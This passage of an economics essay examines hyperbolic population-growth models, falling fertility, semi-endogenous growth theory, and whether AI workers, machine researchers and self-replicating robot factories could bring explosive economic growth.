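This becomes infinite at t₀ because the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero. Near that date the population would double in less than a year, which Kapitza considered nonsense, since people need time to grow up and have children. He therefore added a constant, τ, to stand for the time that a human life takes:

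dN/dt = C/((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

While t₀ is centuries away, τ² is tiny by comparison and growth is hyperbolic as before. As t₀ approaches, τ² becomes the larger term, and the yearly increase cannot exceed C/τ². Adding up the yearly increases gives a population that rises steeply around t₀ and then levels off at πC/τ. The growth rate, which is the yearly increase divided by the population, reaches its maximum of 0.725/τ about 0.43τ years before t₀.

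Kapitza's preferred fit used τ = 42 years, t₀ = 2007 and C = 186 billion. With these values, growth peaks at 0.725/42, or 1.7% a year, in 1989, and the population eventually levels off at about 14 billion. His change to the formula removes the infinity and produces a slowdown broadly like the real one. But growth actually peaked at 2.1–2.3% in 1962 or 1963, so the formula's peak is about a fifth to a quarter too low and some 26 years late.

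Changing τ lets the formula match either the height of the peak or its date, but not both. Kapitza also tried a τ of 55 years, which moves the peak to 1964 but lowers it to 1.3%. A τ of 33 years raises the peak to 2.2% but delays it until 2003. *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* points out that the real turn was also very sharp, and that the equation offers no clear reason why growth should peak or the population level off.

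A deeper problem with reading τ as a biological limit is that Kapitza estimated it by fitting the curve to population figures, and only then observed that 42 years was a reasonable length for a human timescale. If τ measured how fast people can reproduce, no population could sustain growth much above 1.7% a year, but the Hutterites grew more than twice as fast with ordinary human bodies.

Yakovenko keeps the idea of a human timescale but puts it somewhere else. His method is to plot 1/N, the inverse of the population, against time. Hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line sloping down to zero, which makes departures from it easy to see. Between 1800 and 2000 the line is nearly straight and points to zero in 2030. After 2000 the data bend away above it. To describe the bend, Yakovenko replaces the straight line with a curve that approaches zero and turns back up. In its simplest form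 this is

N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

With t₀ at 2030 and τ at 32 years, the population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then shrinks as fast as it grew, to 5.82 billion in 2062, whereas in Kapitza's model it levels off.

The UN Population Division instead expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then decline slowly to 10.2 billion in 2100. It puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, most likely after the mid-2060s. Yakovenko notes that the UN has been moving its expected peak earlier, and that his own date could be off by a decade or two without changing his main findings. Fertility has been falling faster than the UN expected. But Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026) reports that even in the UN's low-birth scenario, the population doesn't peak until 2053, at 8.9 billion.

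The UN-based figure of 8.30 billion for 2026 already exceeds Yakovenko's forecast maximum. He fitted World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but the population in those data was 8.062 billion in mid-2023, and growth of a little over 0.8% a year would have taken it past 8.23 billion by about the start of 2026. For the forecast to hold, births and deaths would also have to become equal within four years, and there are still about 132 million births and 63 million deaths a year.

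The far end of the curve is even less plausible. Falling from 8.23 billion to 5.82 billion in 32 years means losing 2.4 billion people. If ageing raised deaths to an average of 80 million a year, about 2.6 billion people would die over that period. Births would then have to average only about 5 million a year, unless some catastrophe greatly increased deaths. Like the 1960 equation, which required impossibly many births, this curve fits past totals well, and the problem appears only when one works out the births and deaths it requires.

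Yakovenko's formula also gets the growth rates wrong. It implies that growth peaked in 1998, at about 1.6%, which is 35 years after the real peak. He reads the bend in the data as a sign that growth has reached "its natural physical limit, the life-span of a human being". His reason is that twice τ is 64 years, roughly the length of a life, but no mechanism connects the two numbers.

### Whether biology or choice ended the acceleration

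Population growth peaked at less than a third of the extreme rate and little more than half of the Hutterite rate, then fell by more than half. If human bodies had set the limit, growth should have risen close to the ceiling and stayed there. Meanwhile, the physical conditions for growth improved. Life expectancy rose from about 46 years in 1950 to almost 74 in 2026, so many more girls lived long enough to become mothers. But births fell from about 5 per woman in 1950 to a little above 2 today, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Even the 1950 figure was far below what bodies allow. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports a figure of around 0.8 for South Korea.

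People choose their family size only within limits. The UN Population Division points out that many women in fast-growing countries lack access to family planning, while couples in shrinking ones often have fewer children than they want because of poor childcare or an unequal division of housework. But these limits are social, so a society can change them without any change in human biology.

Researchers disagree about why population growth slowed. One family of models, by Korotayev, Malkov and Khaltourina, adds the spread of literacy to the feedback between population and technology. In these models, rising literacy lowers fertility, so the population eventually levels off while the surplus that each person produces keeps growing. Educated women do tend to have fewer children. But *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth* objects that the model does not reproduce the peak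 in the growth of the surplus, which came in the 1960s, at about the same time as the peak in population growth.

Recent evidence also complicates the idea that education alone explains falling fertility. An abstract by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), reports that most of the fall in fertility has taken place outside the rich countries and among women with less money and schooling. They fitted a model with one common trend to data from 236 countries since 1950. The common trend peaked in 1978, and separate trends in each country now push fertility down, with 219 of them pointing downward. They find that none of the usual explanations accounts for this pattern, and conjecture that modern life raises the cost of a third child and lowers the cost of childlessness. They think humanity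 is probably already below replacement fertility, and see no economic force that would return it to 2.1 children per woman. The blog post comments that birth control, which arrived with long delays, may explain more than they allow.

Fertility can change quickly. *Demographic Transitions* (Fernández-Villaverde and Guner, 2026) compares the shift from high to low birth and death rates across countries and finds that later transitions were substantially faster than earlier ones. Reversing the change may be harder, partly for biological reasons. In countries whose populations have already peaked, half of the women will be too old to have children naturally by the late 2030s, so a later recovery in family size would start with fewer potential mothers. For the 24 of these countries with the lowest fertility, the UN Population Division estimates a 0.1% chance of returning to 2.1 births per woman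 within thirty years.

If population growth is limited by people choosing to have small families, the limit may not last, because people who choose larger families leave more descendants. A community of 50,000 that kept growing by 4% a year would reach 8 billion in about 300 years. This assumes that children keep their parents' habits, but Hutterite families have become much smaller since the 1950s. Even if the habits lasted, 300 years would be far too slow to affect a takeoff.

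### Longer lives and artificial wombs

Even if nobody died from now on, population growth would rise only from 0.83% to about 1.6% a year, still below its 1960s peak. If every child already survived to have children, preventing deaths in old age would add people but would not raise the long-run growth rate.

Longer fertile lives would raise the maximum growth rate only slightly. Even if women never stopped having children and kept up the same pace of about two births every three years, growth would rise from 7.8% to 8.5% a year. A daughter born when her mother is 60 adds little to a population that has been doubling every nine years, because the mother's earlier daughters have already produced children and grandchildren.

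An artificial womb that could carry a child from conception to birth would be a bigger change, because the number of women would no longer limit the number of births. Growth would then depend on how many children adults could raise. If children need care for twenty years and each adult supports m of them at a time, the fastest steady growth rate is about ln(1 + m)/20. With ten children per adult, the population would grow 12% a year. Growth of 30% a year would require each adult to support about 400 children, and the first of those children would still take twenty years to start work.

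## Whether slow population growth means slow economic growth

World population is growing by 0.83% a year, and even the biological ceiling of 7.4% is far below explosive growth. Neither rate directly limits how fast output can grow, because output per person can grow too. Over the long run, output per person grows mainly because people find better ways of doing things, and the number of people affects how many they find.

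Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of most things an economy needs. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but somebody has to write the program only once. A firm can double its output by building a second factory with as many machines and workers as the first and reusing the design. If it also improves the design, output more than doubles. A larger population contains more potential inventors, and everyone can benefit from each invention.

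### Kremer's model

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this point with Malthus's assumption that technology limits how many people the land can feed. In the model, an invention raises income for a while and the population grows in response. Income then falls back to its old level because land is fixed, so each extra person adds less output than the one before. If labour has an exponent α of about 2/3 in the production function, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

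Kremer also assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the population P, and population growth keeps pace with it:

(1/P) dP/dt = cP/(1 − α)

Here c measures how inventive each person is. This is the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth and almost exactly the 1960 equation, but now with an economic mechanism behind it.

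Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from a million years ago, when there were about 125,000 early humans, to 1990, when there were 5.3 billion people. Population growth averaged less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, 0.037% from then to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. Across the series, each extra billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point higher. The early figures are rough, but Kremer argues that the growth rates are so small that even a large proportional error changes them little in absolute terms.

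Part of the close fit comes from the last few centuries, when both population and its growth rate rose steeply. The later studies that found hyperbolic growth only in the industrial era are also evidence against a single law covering a million years. The results of Kremer's own tests were mixed on whether the relationship changed around 1800.

The second test avoids this problem by comparing places at one date. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several regions and almost ended contact between them. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster.

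| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |

By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars, followed by the hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. If technology had nothing to do with initial population, there would be a 1 in 24 chance of the four surviving regions ranking in the same order on both.

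That is suggestive, but it is a sample of only four regions, and large regions differ from small ones in other ways, such as probably having more kinds of plants and animals worth domesticating. The model also predicts population densities less well than it predicts their ranking. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's density in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, about a sixth of the real figure. The match also required assuming that people were about six times as inventive as the world population figures imply. Kremer attributes some of the gap to poor data and differences in land.

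The comparison works only because the regions were isolated. Kremer points out that Belgium is rich despite its small population because it can use what the rest of the world invents. In a connected world, the relevant population is everyone whose ideas others can use.

Kremer's fuller model also explains why population growth stopped accelerating. People can have children only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, population can't keep up and income per person rises. At high incomes people choose smaller families, and population growth falls.

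### From researchers to growth

If technology still grew at a rate proportional to the population, it should now be improving more than twice as fast as in 1960, when there were 3 billion people. Productivity growth in the United States has instead been stable or falling. Semi-endogenous growth theory accounts for this by allowing improvements to get harder to find. Its central equation is

(1/A) dA/dt = cR^λ/A^β

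A is the stock of ideas, measured by how productive they make people, R is the number of researchers, and c is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce improvements twice as fast, and at lower values they partly repeat one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to make. At β = 0 they get no harder, and a constant number of researchers can keep productivity growing at a constant rate forever.

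Suppose that researchers increase at a rate n and productivity grows at a steady rate g. The top of the fraction, R^λ, then grows at λn, and the bottom, A^β, grows at βg. For growth to stay steady the two must match, so λn = βg, and

g = λn/β

The number of researchers can grow faster than the population only until everyone is a researcher, so in the long run n equals the population growth rate. Jones's version also multiplies the result by a number, here equal to 1, that converts growth in ideas into growth in output per person.

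With λ = 1 and β = 3, productivity grows by about 1.3% a year if the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, as fast as the Hutterite population once did. Even at the biological ceiling of 7.4%, productivity grows by only about 2.5% a year. Total output would then grow by 9.9% a year, because the number of workers would also grow by 7.4%. For total output to grow by 30% a year, the population would have to grow by 22.5% a year.

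### How hard ideas are to find

These results depend heavily on β. The usual estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which compares the growth of various technologies with the research effort behind them. For the American economy, it measures research effort by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or by 4.3% a year, while productivity growth has not risen.

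The calculation is simplest for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but by 2014 it took more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain that growth. Growth per researcher therefore fell by 6.8% a year. Dividing 6.8 by 35 gives a β of about 0.2. In the economy as a whole, growth per researcher fell a little more slowly, by 5.3% a year. But productivity rose far more slowly than transistor counts, so β is much higher, at 3.4. Later papers round it to 3.

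The estimates range from 7.2 for one measure of corn yields to −0.9 for one measure of cotton yields. The negative value would mean that improvements were getting easier. The table shows what some of these estimates imply for productivity growth when λ = 1.

| Estimate of β | Researchers grow 0.83% a year | 4% a year | 7.4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (computer chips) | 4.2% | 20% | 37% |
| 1.1 (sales of listed companies) | 0.8% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
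| 3 (American economy, rounded) | 0.3% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| 7.2 (corn, highest estimate) | 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

If the whole economy were like the chip industry, ordinary human reproduction could support explosive growth. Past evidence suggests that it isn't, but the range shows that any ceiling biology sets on economic growth depends on the value of β.

Accounting for duplicated research effort changes the growth estimate only slightly. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) reports that if λ is 3/4 instead of 1, the same data give a β of about 2 instead of 3. Growth depends on the ratio λ/β, which rises only from 0.33 to 0.375. Estimates from other methods differ more. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, describes a meta-analysis that found only weakly diminishing returns to the stock of existing ideas, which implies a β below 1. A companion analysis found strongly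 diminishing returns to extra research effort, which implies a low λ and lowers the growth estimate again.

Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, reviews the objections to the work of Bloom and colleagues. One is that they measured the wrong outputs. Crop researchers also work on resistance to pests and drought, which may not show up in average yields. Clancy accepts this but doubts that it can explain the whole decline in research productivity. Research on corn has grown 6- to 20-fold, so the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83–95% for researchers to be as productive as before. Studies of German and Chinese firms find the same decline, while in Japan research productivity rose in some industries and fell in others.

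A newer challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which followed the patents of all American firms for 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending have risen, but firms' growth has fallen after accounting for growth in their patents. If patents are a fair measure of ideas, people find ideas as easily as ever, and the name of the theory's main parameter is misleading. The theory's arithmetic still holds, because β was estimated from researchers and growth, with no separate count of ideas. But a weak link between ideas and growth might be easier to fix than a shortage of ideas.

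### Why the long run can take a century

The formula describes growth after everything except population has stopped changing. Over a few decades, other things change too, and they can affect growth more than population does. Jones breaks down American growth in output per person since 1950, about 2% a year, as follows.

| Source | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Larger share of people doing research | 0.7 |
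| More schooling | 0.5 |
| Population growth | 0.3 |
| Better use of talent and other resources | 0.3 |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 |

Population growth accounts for less than a fifth of the total. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014), an earlier version of this breakdown, attributed more than three quarters of the growth to schooling and research, but it didn't account for better use of talent, which reflects mainly the decline of discrimination against women and Black Americans. The split between research share and population is less certain than it looks in the table, because Jones assumed that λ/β was 1/3 and that the labour force grew by 1% a year, then assigned the rest of the growth from ideas to a rising research share.

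Direct counts of researchers still support the general point. In the rich countries of the OECD, plus China and Russia, the number of researchers grew by 3.0% a year between 2003 and 2018, several times as fast as population is growing now. In the United States, growth in research staff slowed from 3.4% a year before 2003 to 2.1% afterwards.

None of these sources of growth can last forever. Americans born in the 1880s had about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but later generations have had no more. Each year of school makes a worker perhaps 5–7% more productive, and lifespan limits how many years anyone can spend there. Better schooling could permanently replace population growth only if educated parents made their children learn proportionally faster in every generation, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do. Once schooling, the research share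 and the other sources have levelled off, the formula predicts that output per person will grow by about 0.3% a year if the population grows by 1%.

Slow population growth may not slow economic growth for a long time, because the number of researchers can still rise. Jones counts fewer than 10 million full-time researchers in the world, or one or two in every thousand people. Development in China, India and elsewhere could multiply that number by three to seven. If income rises with the cube root of the number of researchers (λ/β = 1/3), this would eventually raise incomes by 44–91%. Women were still under 12% of American inventors in 2016, and Jones cites an estimate that removing the barriers they face could add up to 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth for a century.

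Suppose productivity is growing by 1% a year, with λ = 1 and β = 3, and drawing on this reserve raises the number of researchers tenfold, overnight and permanently. Productivity growth would jump to 10% a year, then fall to 5% after a little over three years, 2.5% after ten and 1% after thirty, because the easier improvements get used up. Nobody could train that many scientists overnight, so a real expansion would produce a smaller boost spread over decades.

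The total gain from adding human researchers is also limited. If all 8.3 billion people did research as well as today's researchers, productivity would eventually be about nine times what it would otherwise be, but nobody would be left to produce goods and services. At a continuous rate of 30% a year, output grows ninefold in 7.3 years. Human researchers can therefore sustain ordinary growth for a long time while the population barely grows, but they can't sustain explosive growth for long unless β is much lower than the economy-wide estimate.

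### If the population shrinks

With a constant population, productivity in this theory still rises without limit, only ever more slowly. A shrinking population has a much worse effect. If researchers decline at a rate η and productivity starts out growing at g₀, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling:

A₀(1 + βg₀/(λη))^(1/β)

A₀ is the initial stock. If productivity growth starts at 1% and the population shrinks by 1% a year, then with λ = 1 and β = 3 the ceiling is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6 times today's level. With λ = 3/4 and β = 2, it is about 1.9 times. Even if ideas never got harder to find, income would stop at 2.7 times its present level. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" result, because living standards stagnate while the population gradually disappears.

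This limit is real, but it takes hold slowly, and the UN does not expect world population to peak until the 2080s. It also depends on research effort falling along with the population. A rising share of people working in research could offset the decline for decades, and if machines did the research, research effort would no longer depend on population.

### Did the singularity end in 1960?

For thousands of years, the doubling time of world output kept shrinking, and extending the trend puts a singularity in the early twenty-first century. Around 1960 the shrinking stopped. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that falling population growth ended the trend. Before then, more output meant more food, which led to more people, more inventors and still more output. Modern economies turn extra output into machines such as tractors, which can replace workers but can't invent anything. Alexander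 adds that AI could restore the loop by letting people turn money into researchers again.

The link between output and births in Kremer's model did break, but the timing fits less well. Population growth peaked in the early 1960s, but the population has more than doubled since, so in Kremer's simple model technology would have kept accelerating. Even in the version where ideas get harder to find, Kremer expected technology to keep accelerating for a while after population growth began to fall, because of the delayed effect of earlier growth. American research effort also kept growing much faster than the population. The argument can therefore explain why economic growth stopped accelerating so soon only if ideas became harder to find or harder to turn into growth.

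The historical trend is also less certain than it looks. Alexander judged it largely by eye, from graphs of poorly known figures. When judging the trend in income per person, he left out the periods of decline, and he admits the result is sketchy.

Research equipment, such as microscopes and computers, could also accelerate growth. Sandberg describes a model in which research uses both equipment and people. It reaches a singularity even with a fixed population if the exponents on equipment and existing knowledge add up to more than 1. With β at 3, however, the exponent on existing knowledge is −2, so the exponent on equipment would have to exceed 3, which is implausible. A singularity in this model therefore again depends on ideas being much easier to find than the economy-wide estimate implies.

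### Impatience and the supply of savings

Growth also depends on how much people save. Hanson based his 1998 argument that impatience keeps the economy in a slow mode on a simple model, in which investors demand a return of

r = p + g

Here p is the rate at which people discount the future, about 3% a year, and g is now the growth rate of consumption per person. Growth enters the formula because people who expect to be richer later will benefit less from an extra unit of consumption then. If g is 2%, they require a return of 5% a year on their savings.

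Let x be the fraction of the world's capital that people use to make more capital, scaled up to allow for benefits that spill over to others, such as inventions that competitors copy. Capital here includes skills as well as machines. Total output then grows at xr. If population grows at n, total growth is also g + n, and combining the equations gives

total growth = x(p − n)/(1 − x)

The table uses Hanson's value for population growth at the time, 1.4%.

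| x | Return investors demand | Growth of total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.68 (Hanson's estimate for 1995) | 5% | 3.4% |
| 0.80 | 8% | 6.4% |
| 0.90 | 16% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 32% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 160% | 158% |

In the slow mode, at the top of the table, better investment opportunities mainly lead people to save more, and returns barely change. By Hanson's estimates, x rose from 0.13 in 1750 to 0.68 in 1995, while the return rose only from 3% to 5%. In the fast mode, x is close to 1 and people can save little more, so further improvements in technology lead almost entirely to higher returns and faster growth.

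A few brilliant inventions would not cause the switch. Investors race to be first, so someone starts each project as soon as it promises the ordinary market return, and the race uses up any extra profit. To raise the market return, a technology must improve the worst project that investors still fund, which means improving almost every kind of investment. Cheap electricity generation would not be enough, for example, because consumers pay mostly for delivery. The switch also requires that investments on balance benefit people other than the investor, and that population growth stay below the discount rate.

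Hanson thought that no single technology was likely to meet these conditions soon, but that many together might by about 2150. That date comes from extending a trend through four points, the earliest of which uses data from only two countries. Impatience is a weaker barrier than the biological ones, because a high enough return overcomes it. In the model, people with an ordinary 3% discount rate save enough for explosive growth once investments pay 32% a year. Machines that could do most human work might offer such returns, since nearly every project uses labour.

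## Replacing births with copied software and built machines

Raising a worker takes about twenty years, and even if people had as many children as biologically possible, the workforce would grow by only 7.4% a year. A computer can copy a program in minutes, and each copy starts with all the skills of the original. If copied programs and manufactured robots can do people's work, the supply of labour will depend on how fast an economy can produce chips, machines and electricity rather than on births.

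### Hanson's copied minds

Hanson published an early version of this idea in the 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*. According to its abstract in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, fast and cheap replication would let minds copied into computers multiply quickly. Wages would fall, but total wealth should rise.

Hanson explained the method for a wider audience in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). A scanner records the position and type of every part of every neuron in one person's brain. A computer combines this scan with models of how each kind of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. If the scan and the models are accurate enough, the program responds as the original brain would. The first such emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy perhaps thousands or less. An employer would train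 a few emulations intensively and copy the best, instead of educating each worker for years. AI has since advanced by other routes, but the economics is the same for any program that can do a person's job.

Hanson gave three reasons why workers that run on computers would speed up growth. Firms could make them much faster than people can raise and educate children, which by itself might double or quadruple growth rates. Computers get cheaper much faster than output grows, so these workers would keep getting cheaper too. And as the economy sped up, people would use and study computers more, so computers would improve even faster.

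Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) puts numbers on the first two reasons. In its simplest model, output grows at the rate

g = (a + Hh + Cp)/(1 − K − C)

Here a is the growth of general technology (1% a year), h is human population growth (1.5%), and p is the rate at which computer prices fall (35%, a halving every two years). H, C and K measure how strongly output responds to human labour, computers and all other capital, respectively. K is 0.5. As machines become able to do human jobs, labour's weight of 0.25 shifts from H to C.

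| Who does the work | H | C | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, helped by computers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines, except for some jobs that stay human | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines only | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

In the middle row, customers still pay for some services because a person provides them, but growth is just above the explosive threshold. Human jobs don't cap growth here because the model sets the elasticity of substitution at 1, and the weak-link argument requires a value below 1.

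Nearly all of the acceleration comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling (p = 0), the formula would give 4.3% growth even with machines doing everything. Hanson deliberately assumed diminishing returns, so doubling all the workers and capital multiplies output by only 1.7. Under that assumption, copying workers greatly accelerates growth only if the copies also keep getting cheaper.

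Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles within weeks or months rests on a different argument, from the 2008 article. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting and gathering. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles about every 15. The switch to farming therefore sped up growth about 250 times, and the switch to industry about 60 times. Hanson wrote that another switch of this size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months.

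Even three months is six times faster than Hanson's own model implies. The extrapolation uses only two past switches, one known from very rough population estimates. It contains no mechanism that would make the next switch as large as the last. Hanson later wrote on his blog that the published opening was a bit too bold, and that his last draft had said only that such a break "may" follow.

### Machine researchers in the formula for ideas

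In semi-endogenous growth theory, productivity eventually grows at λn/β, where n is the growth rate of research effort. With human researchers, n can't stay above population growth forever. If machines do most of the research and their number doubles every year, n is 69%, and with λ = 1 and β = 3, productivity growth approaches 23% a year. If machines also replace the workers who produce goods, and both these machines and the equipment they use double every year, total output grows by about 92% a year.

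Productivity growth takes time to reach that pace. If it starts at 1% a year, it reaches 3.5% after two years, 10% after four and 17% after six. Over the first ten years, productivity rises about 3.6-fold, which would take 127 years at 1% a year.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) centres on this calculation. It estimates that research effort must roughly double every year to fit a century of technical progress into a decade. AI was growing far faster than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that each year AI companies could run about 25 times as many copies of a model of given ability as the year before, because programs were becoming more efficient and companies were buying more chips. Even their conservative case, in which AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches the human total, gives roughly three centuries of progress in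 ten years.

These figures assume that research consists only of thinking, but it also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments. If these account for 30% of research and don't grow, the long-run growth rate falls from 23% to 16%. That again assumes an elasticity of 1. If thinking is a poorer substitute for experiments, growth falls further as experiments become scarcer relative to thinking.

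MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a more pessimistic case, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. In this case, as researchers run out of tasks they can do in parallel, each tenfold increase in their number adds only a fixed amount to the rate of progress. A ten-million-fold increase would then raise productivity growth from 1.5% to about 20%, even if ideas never got harder to find. Once ideas do get harder to find, a century of progress in a decade can no longer be safely assumed.

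So far the number of machines has grown at a fixed rate. In practice, owners can use output to buy more machines. Suppose there are M machines, each producing A units of output a year, and that a share s of output pays for new ones, with a unit of output buying one machine. Then

dM/dt = sAM

The number of machines, M, grows at the rate sA. If technology doesn't improve, that rate is constant and growth is exponential, however high the rate. If some of the machines do research, A rises, and so does the growth rate. With λ = 1 and β = 3, A eventually grows a quarter as fast as M, so each doubling of M raises its growth rate by about 19%. This is hyperbolic growth with ε = 1/4. Once machines are doubling every year and productivity is growing a quarter as fast, the singularity is 5.8 years away. If productivity is growing by only 1% a year when the machines begin to double annually, the singularity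 is about nine and a half years away.

The similar loop in Kremer's model stopped working when richer families began to have fewer children. Machine owners have no such reason to stop investing as they get richer.

### The case as it stood in 2021 and 2023

This loop is the main argument of *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation. Davidson found that a wide range of standard growth models predict explosive growth if machines can substitute well enough for people. They predict it even though ideas get harder to find, because research effort would grow at an accelerating rate.

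Davidson gave a more than one-in-three chance that robots able to do any human job more cheaply would bring explosive growth. He thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would keep growth below 30%, but admitted that he had spent very little time on that question. The bottlenecks included regulation, physical experiments and the time people need to adjust, so the second figure is close to a guess about the limits at issue here.

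Davidson was unpersuaded by the objection that nobody had ever seen 30% growth, because 3% growth would have looked just as impossible in 1400. He took more seriously the lack of any sign of acceleration in economic statistics, which he thought made explosive growth unlikely for about twenty years. He also accepted that a few essential tasks might resist automation. Experts surveyed about growth up to 2100 were far more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that average growth per person would stay below 5% a year. But Davidson noted that they did not specialise in such long forecasts, and that the survey showed them only twentieth-century data and didn't mention AI.

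Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, built on Davidson's work by weighing the arguments for and against explosive growth. They gave three arguments for it: the number of digital workers could grow fast, production might have increasing returns to scale once labour could grow along with the other inputs, and rapid automation could cause a large temporary jump in output.

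In *The limits to explosive growth*, the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, objects that such results follow trivially from "knife edge" assumptions. Growth eventually slows if returns to machines and other inputs diminish even slightly, while output accelerates towards infinity if they increase slightly. Hanson's model can be very sensitive to such small changes. In a version where computers and other technology improve with use, reducing labour's weight from 0.25 to 0.241 shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit.

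The objection is right about the very long run but much weaker over a decade. If technology stands still, machines at first double every year, and 1% more machines produce only 0.9% more output, then output growth falls every year but stays above 30% for fifteen years. By then the machines have multiplied more than a thousandfold. With Hanson's much stronger diminishing returns, growth stays above 30% for about five years. The knife edge therefore matters for whether growth would keep accelerating, but not for whether it would be explosive for a while.

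### From human hands to robot factories

AI software without robots would leave physical work to people. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to begin by directing human workers. Workers would wear phones with cameras and microphones, and AI would watch them work and advise them in real time. It would also reorganise factories and coordinate large projects.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output by comparing average workers and firms with the best. In manual jobs, the best workers in a firm produce 1.5–2 times as much as the average worker, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. People who lost office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these factors gives about 12, which they round to a tenfold increase.

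A tenfold increase would be enough for almost eight years of growth at 30%, without robots or extra births. But the gain happens only once, and Davidson and Hadshar call the method rough. They assume that AI can bring ordinary firms up to the level of the best ones, and that people will accept minute-by-minute instructions from a machine. They also note that the speed of this stage depends on human adaptability and regulation.

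After that, robots would have to take over the physical work. The number of robots in the world last doubled over six years, but human workers built them and demand was limited. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply on their own by comparing what American factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that output were more factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years, or less with compounding. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.

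Their other estimate is based on how long a robot takes to pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 each would do so in five months. They raise the figure to about a year because building new factories is slower and more expensive than renting space in old ones. In the main text they settle on roughly a year for the first doubling, but at the end of the appendix they suggest a few years.

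MacAskill and Moorhouse reach similar figures. They estimate that a robot would pay for itself in under six months. Their automated factories take two years to copy themselves and use three-quarters of their capacity to do so, which means they would double about every two and a half years. The payback times hold only if robots keep earning human wages. Their work would sell for much less once robots were plentiful, so the shortest estimates apply only to the early years.

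In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) avoids that problem by counting the physical inputs factories need. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. The American government publishes tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder combines these with data on each industry's equipment to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if robots and computers did all the work and technology did not improve. Today Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment, because extra factories would have no workers. If machines could do the work, extra factories would be worth building.

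Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* gives the detailed calculation, which accounts for construction delays, poorer ores and the switch away from fossil fuels. The faster figures in the table assume that factories run around the clock, and the slower figures assume that they run as hard as they could in a national emergency.

| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots, at first | about 1 year, or a few years |
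| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Automated factories | 2.5 years |
| *The AI industrial explosion part 1* | Physical output, all reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| *The AI industrial explosion part 1* | Physical output, part consumed | 1.2 to 2.2 years |

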